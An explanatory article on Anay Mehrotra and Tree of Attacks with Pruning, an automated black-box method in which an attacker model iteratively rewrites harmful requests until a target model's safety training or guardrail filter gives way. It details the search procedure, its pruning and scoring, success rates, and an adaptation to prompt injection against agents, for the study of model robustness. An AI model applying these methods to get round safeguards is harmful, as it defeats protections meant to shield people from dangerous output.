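# Anay Mehrotra and Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an automated test of language model safeguards

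## Who Anay Mehrotra is and what problem TAP addressed

Anay Mehrotra is a computer scientist who works mainly on the theory of machine learning. Mehrotra is the lead author of the late 2023 paper that introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method in which one language model searches for prompts that make another break its safety rules. In the paper's tests, TAP got GPT-4, then among the strongest models on the market, to answer 90% of a set of harmful requests.

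Mehrotra was an undergraduate at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur and represented it at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest between universities. Mehrotra then completed a doctorate at Yale University, advised by Amin Karbasi and Manolis Zampetakis, and is now a Motwani postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, hosted by Amin Saberi. Stanford's theorists set up the Motwani fellowships in 2017, in honour of Rajeev Motwani, to support early-career researchers in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Computer Science Theory Group's *Motwani Post-docs*. Stanford University's profile *Anay Mehrotra* gives the main research interest as machine learning where the standard assumptions fail, such as when data are missing or selectively observed. It also lists the foundations and safety of generative AI, and mentions a best paper award at COLT, a leading conference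 on learning theory.

Judging by the titles in the bibliography dblp, TAP is Mehrotra's only paper about jailbreaks. Under *Anay Mehrotra*, dblp lists eighteen conference papers and one journal article up to January 2026. The early ones are mostly about fairness in ranking and selection, and the later ones are mostly about statistics and the theory of language generation.

Part of the explanation is that Mehrotra wrote the paper with both of his advisers and four people who worked at Robust Intelligence, a company that sold security for AI systems. The four were Paul Kassianik, Blaine Nelson, Hyrum Anderson and Yaron Singer. Singer had co-founded the company and ran it. Mehrotra listed both Yale and Robust Intelligence as affiliations. The networking firm Cisco (2024) later bought the company and announced in September 2024 that the deal was complete.

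Robust Intelligence sold an "AI Firewall" that checks a model's inputs and outputs, and news that models' built-in protections are weak was good for that business. This is a reason to distinguish the company's statements from the paper's. In its announcement of the paper, *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* (2023), the company called the vulnerability "universal across LLM technology". The paper, released the same day, reported that one model, Meta's small Llama-2-Chat-7B, resisted the attack far better than the rest. Mehrotra's views on AI safety are on record mainly in jointly written papers, and the arguments below belong to all seven authors.

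### Safety training, guardrails and jailbreaks

A language model learns from a huge amount of text, and some of what it learns is dangerous. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. This often relies on human feedback, where people judge the model's replies and the training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. For GPT-4, OpenAI also hired experts from a range of fields to write prompts that would expose the model's failures, which took a great deal of labour.

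Safety training changes the model, while a guardrail is a separate filter that checks inputs or outputs and blocks the harmful ones. Llama Guard, which Mehrotra and his co-authors later tested, is a small language model that reads a prompt together with the reply and labels the pair safe or unsafe. In their set-up, the user sees a stock refusal in place of any unsafe reply. News coverage and company announcements tend to use "guardrails" for both safety training and filters, but the distinction is useful because a filter may still catch what safety training has let through.

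A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give information its developer trained it to refuse. The word comes from phone security, where it means removing a manufacturer's restrictions on a device. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for instructions on cutting down a stop sign. The prompt succeeds only if the model gives relevant instructions, so it fails if the model refuses or explains how to make a stop sign. A reply on another subject does not count, even if it is alarming.

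The preprint also states the task as an optimisation problem. Given a harmful request G, a function Judge(G, R) scores the model's reply R from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a reply that fully satisfies the request. The aim is to find the prompt P with the highest expected score, E[Judge(G, R)], among prompts that are meaningful in some language the model has learned. The score is an expected value because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. The formula doesn't specify the wording of the reply or use the model's internal workings, so a method can pursue this goal by sending prompts and reading the replies.

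### Why the attack had to be automated, black-box and readable

By 2023 people had found many jailbreaks by hand and were sharing them on public websites. Finding them took patience and a sense of how models behave, and the process was too slow for a developer who wants to test every new version of a model against hundreds of requests. An automated method takes a harmful request and returns a working jailbreak prompt without human help. Mehrotra and colleagues thought such a method could also help with safety training by supplying some of the adversarial prompts that OpenAI had paid experts to write.

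Someone with black-box access to a model can send prompts and read replies but cannot see its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Most people have only this kind of access to commercial models. The TAP preprint cites an earlier paper that Anderson co-wrote, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", on this point. An attack that works with only black-box access also shows that keeping a model's details secret is not enough to protect it. Earlier in 2023, three other researchers, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, had posed the design of automated black-box attacks as an open problem.

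Requiring readable prompts makes for a harder test of a defence, although a string of gibberish that works is still a jailbreak. Gibberish has unusual patterns of characters that make it fairly easy to detect, so a developer can screen out these attacks and still be exposed to a plainly worded prompt. Mehrotra and colleagues also suspected that meaningless strings carry over less well from one model to another. With readable prompts, people can also see afterwards which wording got past the model's safeguards.

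Mehrotra and his colleagues compared TAP with two earlier methods, and only the newer one already met all three demands. The older is GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. GCG adds a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to the end of a harmful request. It then uses the model's weights to calculate which replacements in that string would make the model more likely to start complying, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting string usually reads as nonsense. GCG also needs about 256,000 queries (prompts sent to the model under test), according to the TAP paper.

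GCG needs a model's weights to search for strings, but the strings it finds can also work on commercial models whose weights are private. The New York Times reported in *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023) that GCG's inventors found strings on open models and were surprised that they also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. But an attacker who relies on this cannot steer the search towards the closed model, so the string may not work there.

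TAP builds directly on PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced in October 2023. PAIR needs only black-box access to the model it tests, and it writes prompts in ordinary language. One language model, the attacker, rewrites the harmful request as a new prompt. The model under test, the target, replies, and another model, the evaluator, scores the reply. The attacker reads the prompt, reply and score before writing its next attempt. According to the TAP paper, PAIR found jailbreaks for more than half of a set of harmful requests, on models as strong as GPT-4, in fewer than twenty queries on average.

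Each PAIR run is a single chain, so an attacker that starts from a poor idea may spend the whole run refining it. PAIR's designers knew of this kind of problem and recommended dividing the available queries among many runs of three queries each, which gives more fresh starts but little time to develop any one of them. TAP keeps PAIR's loop but follows several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones. Mehrotra and colleagues wanted a higher success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests for which a method finds at least one jailbreak, without using more queries.

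### Publication, and whether the precautions were enough

The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2023, with experiments on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, among others. In 2024 Mehrotra and colleagues presented it as a poster at the Next Generation of AI Safety workshop, part of the machine learning conference ICML. The final version, by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2024), appeared later that year in the main track of NeurIPS, another of the field's large conferences. It added a second set of 123 harmful requests, the tests against Llama Guard, and newer targets including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

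Mehrotra and his coauthors acknowledge that TAP can help people get harmful material out of public models with fewer resources than before. They published it anyway, arguing that open research on vulnerabilities raises awareness and draws resources into safeguards, which matters more as language models move beyond isolated chatbots into other software. They reported their findings to the affected organisations, and according to the preprint they did this before going public. They released only a handful of working jailbreaks. They also released the code, noting that running it takes some technical knowledge.

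That last point seems to conflict with the paper's introduction, where Mehrotra and his co-authors warn that automated attacks can be used "by anyone without any prior knowledge or understanding of LLMs". Both can be true, because someone running TAP has to install software and set up accounts with the companies whose models it calls, but does not need to know how a jailbreak works. The attacker model supplies that knowledge. The remaining barrier is ordinary programming skill, which will stop people who are idle or merely curious, but probably not many with a serious purpose.

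Withholding examples does even less once the code is public, because the code can produce new ones. The precaution made more sense for the GCG researchers, who also withheld some of their strings, because a GCG string takes a lot of computation to find but anyone can paste it into a chatbot. The valuable part of TAP is the search procedure, which its authors published in full.

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after the vendor repairs it. The TAP researchers had little time to do this. They collected their data between 18 and 30 November 2023, and Robust Intelligence announced the paper on 5 December. Unless the researchers had shared earlier trial runs, the models' developers had at most seventeen days' notice of the reported results. More time might not have helped much, because Robust Intelligence conceded in its announcement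 that its researchers saw no obvious patch that would fundamentally fix the problem.

Disclosure practice has since become more explicit. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, promises developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities, including the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. But the policy defines such a vulnerability partly by whether a specific and feasible technical fix exists. TAP fits that definition poorly because it is a general method for finding weaknesses, and a developer who trains a model to refuse every prompt TAP has found so far can expect TAP to find others.

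So the precautions leave most of the risk in place. A better defence of publication is that it added only modest risk, because PAIR was already public and gave anyone determined to jailbreak GPT-4 in December 2023 a working tool. But the same argument also reduces the benefit of publication. If PAIR had already shown that one language model can jailbreak another, what did the world learn from a more efficient version?

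Javier Rando, a researcher in AI security, raised that question about jailbreak papers in general in a 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts. Rando argues that most new jailbreak papers pursue slightly higher success rates on known weaknesses, and that researchers should by default not work on new jailbreaks unless they can expose a new vulnerability. Rando also observes that people testing a model's robustness still use the original GCG and ignore its marginally improved successors. Some colleagues objected that incremental work trains people and builds shared knowledge. Rando largely agreed, but still wanted that effort to go to more promising problems.

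TAP is open to this criticism, since it exploits the weakness that PAIR had exposed. But the typical attack Rando criticizes improves on its predecessor by about five percentage points, while TAP nearly doubled PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time. A developer who had tested the model with PAIR alone would have wrongly concluded that it withstood more than half of the harmful requests.

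It is harder to establish whether publication drew resources into safeguards, as the authors hoped. In June 2026 the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the class of attacks that GCG belongs to, and pointed to the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a guardrail, as relevant work. Developers have put money and effort into filters of this kind, but it is unclear how much papers like TAP prompted this and how much was a response to the jailbreaks that users kept finding on their own.

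## How TAP searches for a jailbreak

TAP keeps its attempts in a tree. The root holds the original harmful request, and every other node holds one prompt from the attacker, along with a record of the attempts that led to it. Each round of the search adds a layer to the tree, until TAP finds a jailbreak or reaches its last round.

In their main experiments, Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. They needed an attacker that would agree to write jailbreak prompts and an evaluator that would agree to grade harmful replies. TAP needs only black-box access to the attacker, evaluator and target models, so it can run on an ordinary computer if all three are available online.

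### One round of the search

Each round begins with branching, in which the attacker writes several variations of every prompt that survived the previous round. It uses the record of earlier prompts, replies and scores to work out what to change.

The evaluator then checks whether each variation P is a request for the same information as the original request Q. The function Off-Topic(P, Q) is False if it is and True otherwise. For example, if Q is about how to cut down a stop sign, a prompt about how a criminal would cut one down is on topic, but a prompt about how to fix a fallen stop sign is off topic. TAP deletes off-topic prompts before they reach the target.

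The target answers each remaining prompt in a new conversation, so it can't see earlier attempts, but the attacker can see everything that happened on its branch. The evaluator scores each reply R with the Judge function, which compares the reply with the original request rather than the attacker's rewording. In the final version of the paper, Mehrotra and colleagues define Judge as True for a successful jailbreak and False otherwise, but their software uses whole numbers from 1 to 10 and counts only a 10 as True. As soon as a reply scores 10, TAP returns the prompt that produced it and stops.

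If no reply scores 10, TAP adds the new prompts, replies and scores to the record, keeps the highest-scoring prompts and deletes the rest. The attacker starts the next round from the remaining prompts, which may come from different branches and have no history in common. Mehrotra and colleagues intended this so that TAP can try unrelated strategies at the same time.

### How many queries the search can use

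Three settings control the size of the tree. The branching factor b is the number of variations the attacker writes for each remaining prompt, the width w is the maximum number of prompts kept after each round, and the depth d is the maximum number of rounds. In the experiments, b was 4, and w and d were both 10.

The first round starts from a single request, so it sends at most 4 queries. All four prompts can survive, which allows 16 queries in the second round. The width limit then cuts those 16 prompts to 10, so each later round can send at most 40. Over ten rounds, the total is at most 4 + 16 + (8 × 40) = 340. In general, round i sends at most b × min(bⁱ⁻¹, w) queries. The paper also gives a simpler bound of w × b × d = 400, which counts 40 queries for every round.

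The averages in the experiments were far lower, at 22.5 queries per request on GPT-4 Turbo and 28.8 on GPT-4, including requests on which TAP failed. This is partly because TAP stops at the first jailbreak, and the first two rounds together send at most 20 queries. Off-topic pruning probably explains most of the rest. Its effect is clearest on Llama-2-Chat-7B, where TAP succeeded on only 2 of 50 requests and so could rarely stop early. Full searches on the other 48 would have raised the average above 320 queries, but it was 66.4. Deleting a prompt early saves the most queries because the prompt then has no descendants.

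These figures cover only the queries to the target. TAP also calls the attacker for every prompt and the evaluator once or twice per prompt, including prompts it then deletes. Mehrotra and colleagues put the cost of a search against the commercial models at less than three dollars per harmful request.

### What TAP changes in PAIR

With b = 1 and no pruning of either kind, TAP becomes PAIR's single chain. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) found that PAIR was most likely to succeed on its first or second query and that further steps brought diminishing returns. In chains of more than fifty steps, performance fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. The researchers therefore settled on thirty separate chains of three steps each.

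Mehrotra and colleagues found two faults in this arrangement. One is that the chains repeat each other. Every chain starts from the same empty record, and many of the first prompts followed nearly identical strategies, so thirty chains produce far fewer than thirty distinct strategies. TAP requests only four prompts from the same starting point, after which each branch has its own record. Since a model's output depends heavily on the conversation so far, different records should produce different prompts. A July 2024 revision of the PAIR paper divides the chains among three sets of attacker instructions, which should also reduce repetition.

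The other fault is that the attacker drifts. Most of the prompts it wrote in PAIR were off topic. Sending some of these to the target so that the attacker could see them fail made the drift worse, because the attacker was up to 50% more likely to write an off-topic prompt after another off-topic prompt than after an on-topic one. PAIR leaves off-topic prompts in the record, where they lead to more of the same, but TAP deletes them.

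### Which change does the work

Mehrotra and colleagues removed branching and off-topic pruning one at a time to measure the effect of each, running the search against GPT-4 Turbo on 50 harmful requests.

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching, run 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

Without branching, TAP can send only ten queries in ten rounds, while the full version can send up to 400. To make the comparison fair, the researchers ran the version without branching 40 times on each request and counted a success if any run worked. It found jailbreaks for only 24 requests, compared with 42 for full TAP.

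Some of this loss probably comes from the pruning that this version kept. Without branching, a chain ends as soon as the evaluator deletes an off-topic prompt. The averages fit this explanation. If each of the 26 failed requests went through all 40 runs, those runs averaged fewer than two queries each, so most chains ended before the attacker had refined anything. Besides adding variety, branching usually leaves other prompts to continue from when the evaluator deletes one.

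Without off-topic pruning, TAP's success rate fell by 12 percentage points. This result is more surprising, because that version sends the target everything the attacker writes and might be expected to waste queries but find at least as many jailbreaks. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the drop to the width limit. Each round produces up to 40 prompts, and TAP keeps only 10. If off-topic prompts fill all 10 places, TAP deletes every useful prompt and builds the next round on the useless ones. This could happen easily, because an on-topic prompt that meets a flat refusal gets the lowest score, and an off-topic prompt that gets a friendly reply may score no worse.

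The twelve-point difference is only six requests, and the researchers ran the comparison on one target without error bars, so it could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the 18 requests lost without branching, or the rise in queries to about two and a half times the original number.

The scores seem to matter less. In another test, the evaluator gave only a yes or no, and TAP succeeded on 86% of requests with 23.4 queries on average. With yes-or-no scoring, all the unsuccessful prompts tie, and TAP breaks ties arbitrarily, so the ten prompts it keeps are an arbitrary selection of the on-topic ones. This did no visible harm, possibly because a ten-point scale carries less information than it appears to. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a different automated judge that scored replies from 0 to 10, and its scores clustered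 at the two ends. If GPT-4's scores did the same, they gave TAP little basis for ranking the prompts.

TAP also does not depend much on elaborate instructions to the attacker. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed the detailed examples from those instructions, TAP still succeeded on 82% of requests, although it needed 35 queries on average.

### Tree of Thoughts and the evaluator's two jobs

TAP resembles Tree of Thoughts (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a search method in which a language model proposes several next steps towards a solution, rates them and keeps the best few. Yao and colleagues tested it on a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it followed a single line of reasoning, 45% when the search kept one candidate at each step, and 74% when it kept five. The number of candidates kept, called b in Tree of Thoughts, corresponds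 to TAP's width w.

In Tree of Thoughts, each node is part of a solution, such as the first of three sums. Mehrotra and colleagues note that writing a jailbreak does not break down into such steps. Each node in TAP is a complete prompt, so TAP can try it on the target and score the reply, whereas Tree of Thoughts has to estimate whether an unfinished solution is promising.

A search of this kind has to determine which candidates look promising and whether it has finished. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) treats these as separate operations, evaluation and goal testing, and notes that some earlier accounts of Tree of Thoughts conflate them. TAP's Judge function does both. A ranking error may make TAP discard one promising prompt among several, whereas wrongly declaring a jailbreak stops the search and returns a prompt that does not work.

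That second kind of error made TAP ineffective when Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with weaker evaluators. They also tried the guardrail model Llama Guard and a simple program that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak. Neither can check whether a prompt is off topic, so both versions of TAP ran without that filter.

| Evaluator | Success rate on GPT-4 Turbo | Average queries on GPT-4 Turbo | Success rate on Vicuna-13B |
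|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 22.5 | 98% |
| Llama Guard | 26% | 78.7 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4% | 4.4 | 14% |
| Refusal-phrase check | 4% | 5.6 | 24% |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator, the average search against GPT-4 Turbo ended after 4.4 queries, or about one round, because the evaluator mislabeled failed attempts as jailbreaks. The refusal-phrase check produced the same error. Both evaluators stopped most searches too soon even against Vicuna-13B, which TAP could nearly always jailbreak.

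With Llama Guard as the scorer, TAP's searches were long as well as unsuccessful. The missing filter cannot explain much of this, since TAP reached 72% without it when GPT-4 did the scoring. Chao and colleagues had compared several automated judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks, compared with 7% for GPT-4, so TAP probably kept searching after it had found prompts that worked.

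Llama Guard also wrongly flagged 7% of the replies that were not jailbreaks. TAP stops at the first supposed success, so even a low error rate can end the search too early. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 20 failed attempts would be about 77%. Another problem is that Llama Guard checks whether a reply is unsafe, and an unsafe reply may still not answer the original request.

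The comparison favors GPT-4 as evaluator because GPT-4 also decided which jailbreaks counted in the final results. When Chao and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies that were not jailbreaks, more than twice Llama Guard's rate. When GPT-4 is both evaluator and final judge, many of those errors count as successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) highlights this choice by plotting success rates separately for cases where one judge both selects the best reply and rules on it, and cases where a different scorer selects it. But the bias cannot account for most of the gap between evaluators, since the version with GPT-4 as evaluator still succeeded on 76% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo when Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the replies by hand.

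A later study co-written by Paul Kassianik, who also worked on TAP, seems at first to contradict these results. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the model that scored the replies. The share of requests with at least one jailbreak in 25 attempts barely changed, so they concluded that the search doesn't need an expensive judge.

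The difference is that TAP stops after a false success, whereas Panfilov and colleagues had a separate judge check all 25 replies afterwards, so a mistake during the run could not hide a jailbreak found later. When they counted only the prompt that the scoring model ranked highest, stronger scoring models did better. A cheaper evaluator might therefore work in TAP if the search continued after each apparent success and a better judge checked the replies at the end, though this would require more queries to the target. The evaluator would still have to recognise off-topic prompts, which PAIR's evaluator does not have to do.

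## What TAP achieved against GPT-4 and guardrails, and what that shows

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 harmful requests that PAIR's designers had chosen from AdvBench, a larger public collection. Vicuna-13B wrote the prompts for both methods, and GPT-4 scored the replies. The researchers cut each reply off after 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, and counted successes twice, once with GPT-4 as the judge and once by labelling the replies themselves.

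| Target | TAP, GPT-4 judge | PAIR, GPT-4 judge | TAP, hand labels | PAIR, hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 60% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 44% | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 78% | 88% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 56% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 24% | 42% | 22% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 86% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 81% | 76% | 62% |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 94% | 84% | 82% |
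| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

As judged by GPT-4, TAP found jailbreaks on GPT-4 for 45 of the 50 requests, compared with 30 for PAIR. TAP usually needed fewer queries as well, averaging 16.2 on GPT-4o to PAIR's 40.3. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, where TAP averaged 116.2 queries, about twice PAIR's 55.0, so part of TAP's lead may come from trying more prompts.

### How reliable is the 90%?

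Mehrotra and colleagues found that GPT-4 was a lenient judge. It accepted 13% of the replies that were not jailbreaks and missed none that were. They also labelled replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced each one, so that they could not favour TAP. By these labels, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 fell to 74% while PAIR's stayed at 60%, which cut the gap between them from 30 points to 14. On GPT-4 Turbo, the gap shrank from 40 points to 18.

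The hand labels also cast doubt on the finding that GPT-4 missed no jailbreaks. When PAIR attacked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 counted 22 jailbreaks and the researchers counted 29. A judge that missed none would have counted at least 29, so either the researchers applied a different standard or they measured the error rates on a sample without such cases.

The sample of 50 requests is also small. If it were a random draw from all similar requests, the 95% confidence interval around 90% would run from about 79% to 96%. TAP's lead on GPT-4 is only seven requests by the hand count and could be due to chance. But TAP led on all nine targets, which would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

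After finishing most of the experiments, the researchers made 123 new requests to check that they had not tuned TAP to the first 50. TAP succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4 and 85% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 60% and 52% for PAIR. This is good evidence against such tuning, but weaker evidence that TAP works on other kinds of harm, because a language model produced the new requests by varying the old ones.

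In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran TAP on a broader set of 400 text requests, including some that asked for copyrighted text or depended on a supplied document. They criticised older collections such as AdvBench, which by their count contains only 58 distinct behaviours. When one of them searched Google for 20 AdvBench requests, half were easy to answer that way. A jailbreak on AdvBench therefore shows that safety training failed, but it often gives the user little they couldn't find with a search engine.

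On the broader set, TAP succeeded on 43% of requests against GPT-4 and PAIR on 39%. Averaged over all the models, TAP led by less than five points. One likely reason for the small lead is that Mazeika and colleagues saved money by using the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the evaluator, and TAP depends heavily on a good evaluator. They also ran TAP with GPT-4 as both evaluator and target, then reused the resulting prompts on other models. On the 200 requests most like AdvBench's, those prompts worked 67% of the time against GPT-4 and 82% against GPT-4 Turbo. So a separate team using its own requests and judge came close to the original result for GPT-4 Turbo, but only with a strong evaluator.

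### Adding Llama Guard

In the guardrail tests, TAP treated the model and Llama Guard as a single target, so a blocked reply counted as another failed attempt for the attacker to learn from.

| Target | TAP, no guardrail | TAP, Llama Guard | PAIR, no guardrail | PAIR, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 84% | 60% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 80% | 44% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 96% | 78% | 76% |
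| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 44% | 24% | 48% |

TAP kept most of its success but needed more queries on some models. The average rose from 22.5 to 33.9 on GPT-4 Turbo and from 16.2 to 50.0 on GPT-4o. A filter that misses many jailbreaks would have about this effect. If Llama Guard missed 47% of jailbreaks, as it did in the sample PAIR's designers used, and its errors were independent, an attacker would need about two working jailbreaks on average to get one past it.

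On the same assumptions, a filter that caught 99% of jailbreaks would force the attacker to find about a hundred jailbreaks to get one through, which is more than most TAP searches could produce. So the experiment shows that Llama Guard was too weak to stop this attack, but a much better filter might stop it.

Some of PAIR's numbers are odd. Its success rate on Claude 3 Opus doubled, a gain of 12 requests out of 50, when Mehrotra and colleagues added a filter, even though a filter can only turn successes into failures. Variation between runs can explain a rise of a point or two, such as TAP's on GPT-4o, but 12 requests is a lot for that.

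PAIR's query counts are even stranger. On GPT-4, it averaged 39.6 queries without the filter and 14.0 with it, even though it failed more often with the filter. A failed search should use its whole query allowance, so the average should have risen. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, PAIR failed on 96% of requests with the filter but averaged only 15.7 queries, down from 60.0. PAIR seems to have had a much smaller allowance in several of these tests. On GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, it used about as many queries as before, and the filter did not visibly hurt its results. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates TAP's advantage over PAIR on guarded models, although this does not affect TAP's own rates.

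### What follows for safety training

Vicuna-13B is far less capable than GPT-4, but its prompts got past GPT-4's safety training on most requests. An attacker model evidently doesn't need to be as capable as its target to find wording that the target will answer. However, GPT-4 was the evaluator, and since TAP did badly with weaker evaluators, Vicuna probably could not have run the whole search alone. A person who read the replies could do GPT-4's part, though more slowly.

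Keeping the weights secret did not protect GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus from TAP. It gave more protection against GCG, which needs an open model to find its strings. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, the strings GCG found for Vicuna failed on GPT-4 for all 50 requests, possibly because OpenAI had updated the model after GCG's release.

TAP's prompts transferred better to other models. Of the 45 that worked on GPT-4, 31 also worked on GPT-4o and 28 on Gemini Pro, but only 5 worked on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama-2-Chat-7B. PAIR's prompts transferred at similar rates. These counts reflect a lenient standard, since the researchers accepted a transfer if GPT-4 classified it as a jailbreak in any of ten judgments.

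Developers can train models to resist these attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to refuse GCG's strings while GCG kept updating them. GCG then succeeded on 5.5% of requests, compared with 69.5% on a similar model without this training. The training also helped against some plainly worded prompts. Jailbreaks written by people succeeded 13.6% of the time, compared with 66.0%. But TAP still succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.5%, so a developer would probably need to train on several kinds of attack.

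### Is the weakness universal, and are more capable models easier to break?

Robust Intelligence announced that the vulnerability was universal and that more capable models were easier to break. The preprint also drew the second conclusion.

Llama-2-Chat-7B is a clear exception if "universal" means that TAP works on every model. But the same model was vulnerable to GCG, which succeeded on 54% of requests when it could use the weights. In larger tests, Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that every open model they tested was vulnerable to at least one attack, though no single attack worked on every model.

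Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 came closest to resisting every attack. TAP succeeded on 2% of requests against Claude 2 and 2.5% against Claude 2.1, and no other attack reached 5% on either model. But Anthropic's service included filters that the researchers couldn't switch off, so they couldn't tell how much of the resistance came from safety training.

The claim about capability has weaker support. Vicuna-13B is much less capable than GPT-4, and TAP jailbroke it almost every time. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat both started from Llama 2, but Meta put its chat models through several rounds of testing and safety training, whereas Vicuna's developers trained theirs on conversations with commercial chatbots. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, TAP succeeded on 55% of requests against the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and 14% against the Llama 2 Chat model of the same size. Training explains that difference much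 better than capability does.

The researchers also compared models of different sizes, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, within six families. They found no correlation between size and robustness, but large differences in robustness between families.

Results on OpenAI's models give mixed support to the company's claim. By automated scoring, TAP succeeded on 76% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90% against GPT-4, but hand labeling put the rates at 80% and 74%. Claude 3 Opus, a later and stronger model than GPT-3.5, was harder to break than GPT-3.5 by either measure.

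A more plausible idea behind the claim is that a model that follows complicated instructions faithfully may give an attacker more options. When Mehrotra and colleagues tried prompts of their own on Llama-2-Chat-7B, it refused every harmful request and put refusal ahead of any other instruction in the prompt. But developers can also train a capable model to put refusal first, so greater capability need not make a model easier to break.

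Later work by Panfilov and colleagues suggests the opposite. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. More capable models were also better attackers. If this pattern holds, a fixed attacker such as Vicuna will do worse against each new generation of targets, but people running these attacks can also switch to more capable attackers.

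### How newer models compare

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran TAP on 7,826 harmful requests against three Anthropic models. TAP succeeded on 8.52% of the requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.02% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.75% against the later Fable 5.1.

Franco divides successes by "attempts", and for TAP each attempt was a complete search on one request, so the unit is the same as for the 90% on GPT-4. Most other conditions differed. Franco used different requests, a newer uncensored attacker, and a smaller tree with a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3, which allows at most 24 queries, compared with 340 in the original experiments. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified it as harmful.

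The stricter judging explains only a little of the fall. The panel confirmed about 54% of the apparent successes against Opus 4.8, so without the panel the rate would have been about 16%. The smaller tree may not explain much either, because most successes came in the first round or two.

The effect of the new requests and the new attacker is harder to estimate. Testing GPT-4 the same way would have helped, but Franco tested only Anthropic's models. The newer models are probably much harder for TAP to break than GPT-4 was, but the difference between the two percentages does not measure the improvement.

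Fable 5's lower rate partly reflects its empty replies, which can never count as jailbreaks. Across TAP and a second attack, it returned nothing to 44% of prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that did get a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Empty replies do prevent harm, but a model that gives them often may also frustrate people with legitimate questions.

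Franco also tried attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way, regardless of how the model replies. These succeeded in no more than 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on each of the two models tested. Developers seem to have dealt with most fixed tricks, but attacks that are adjusted after each refusal still work some of the time.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted TAP to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. They chose 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, ran four searches for each, and tested every resulting text six times. The attacks succeeded in 4.5% of the tests against GPT-5.

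That 4.5% is a per-attempt rate, and it measures unauthorised actions rather than harmful answers, so it cannot be compared with the 90%. Hofer and colleagues also found that, for about 14% of the combinations, at least one of the four searches succeeded. Another version of the attack, which looked for a single text that would work across many tasks, had almost the same per-attempt rate, 4.7%, but broke 30% of the combinations. Attacks with nearly equal per-attempt rates can therefore differ twofold in how many combinations they eventually break.

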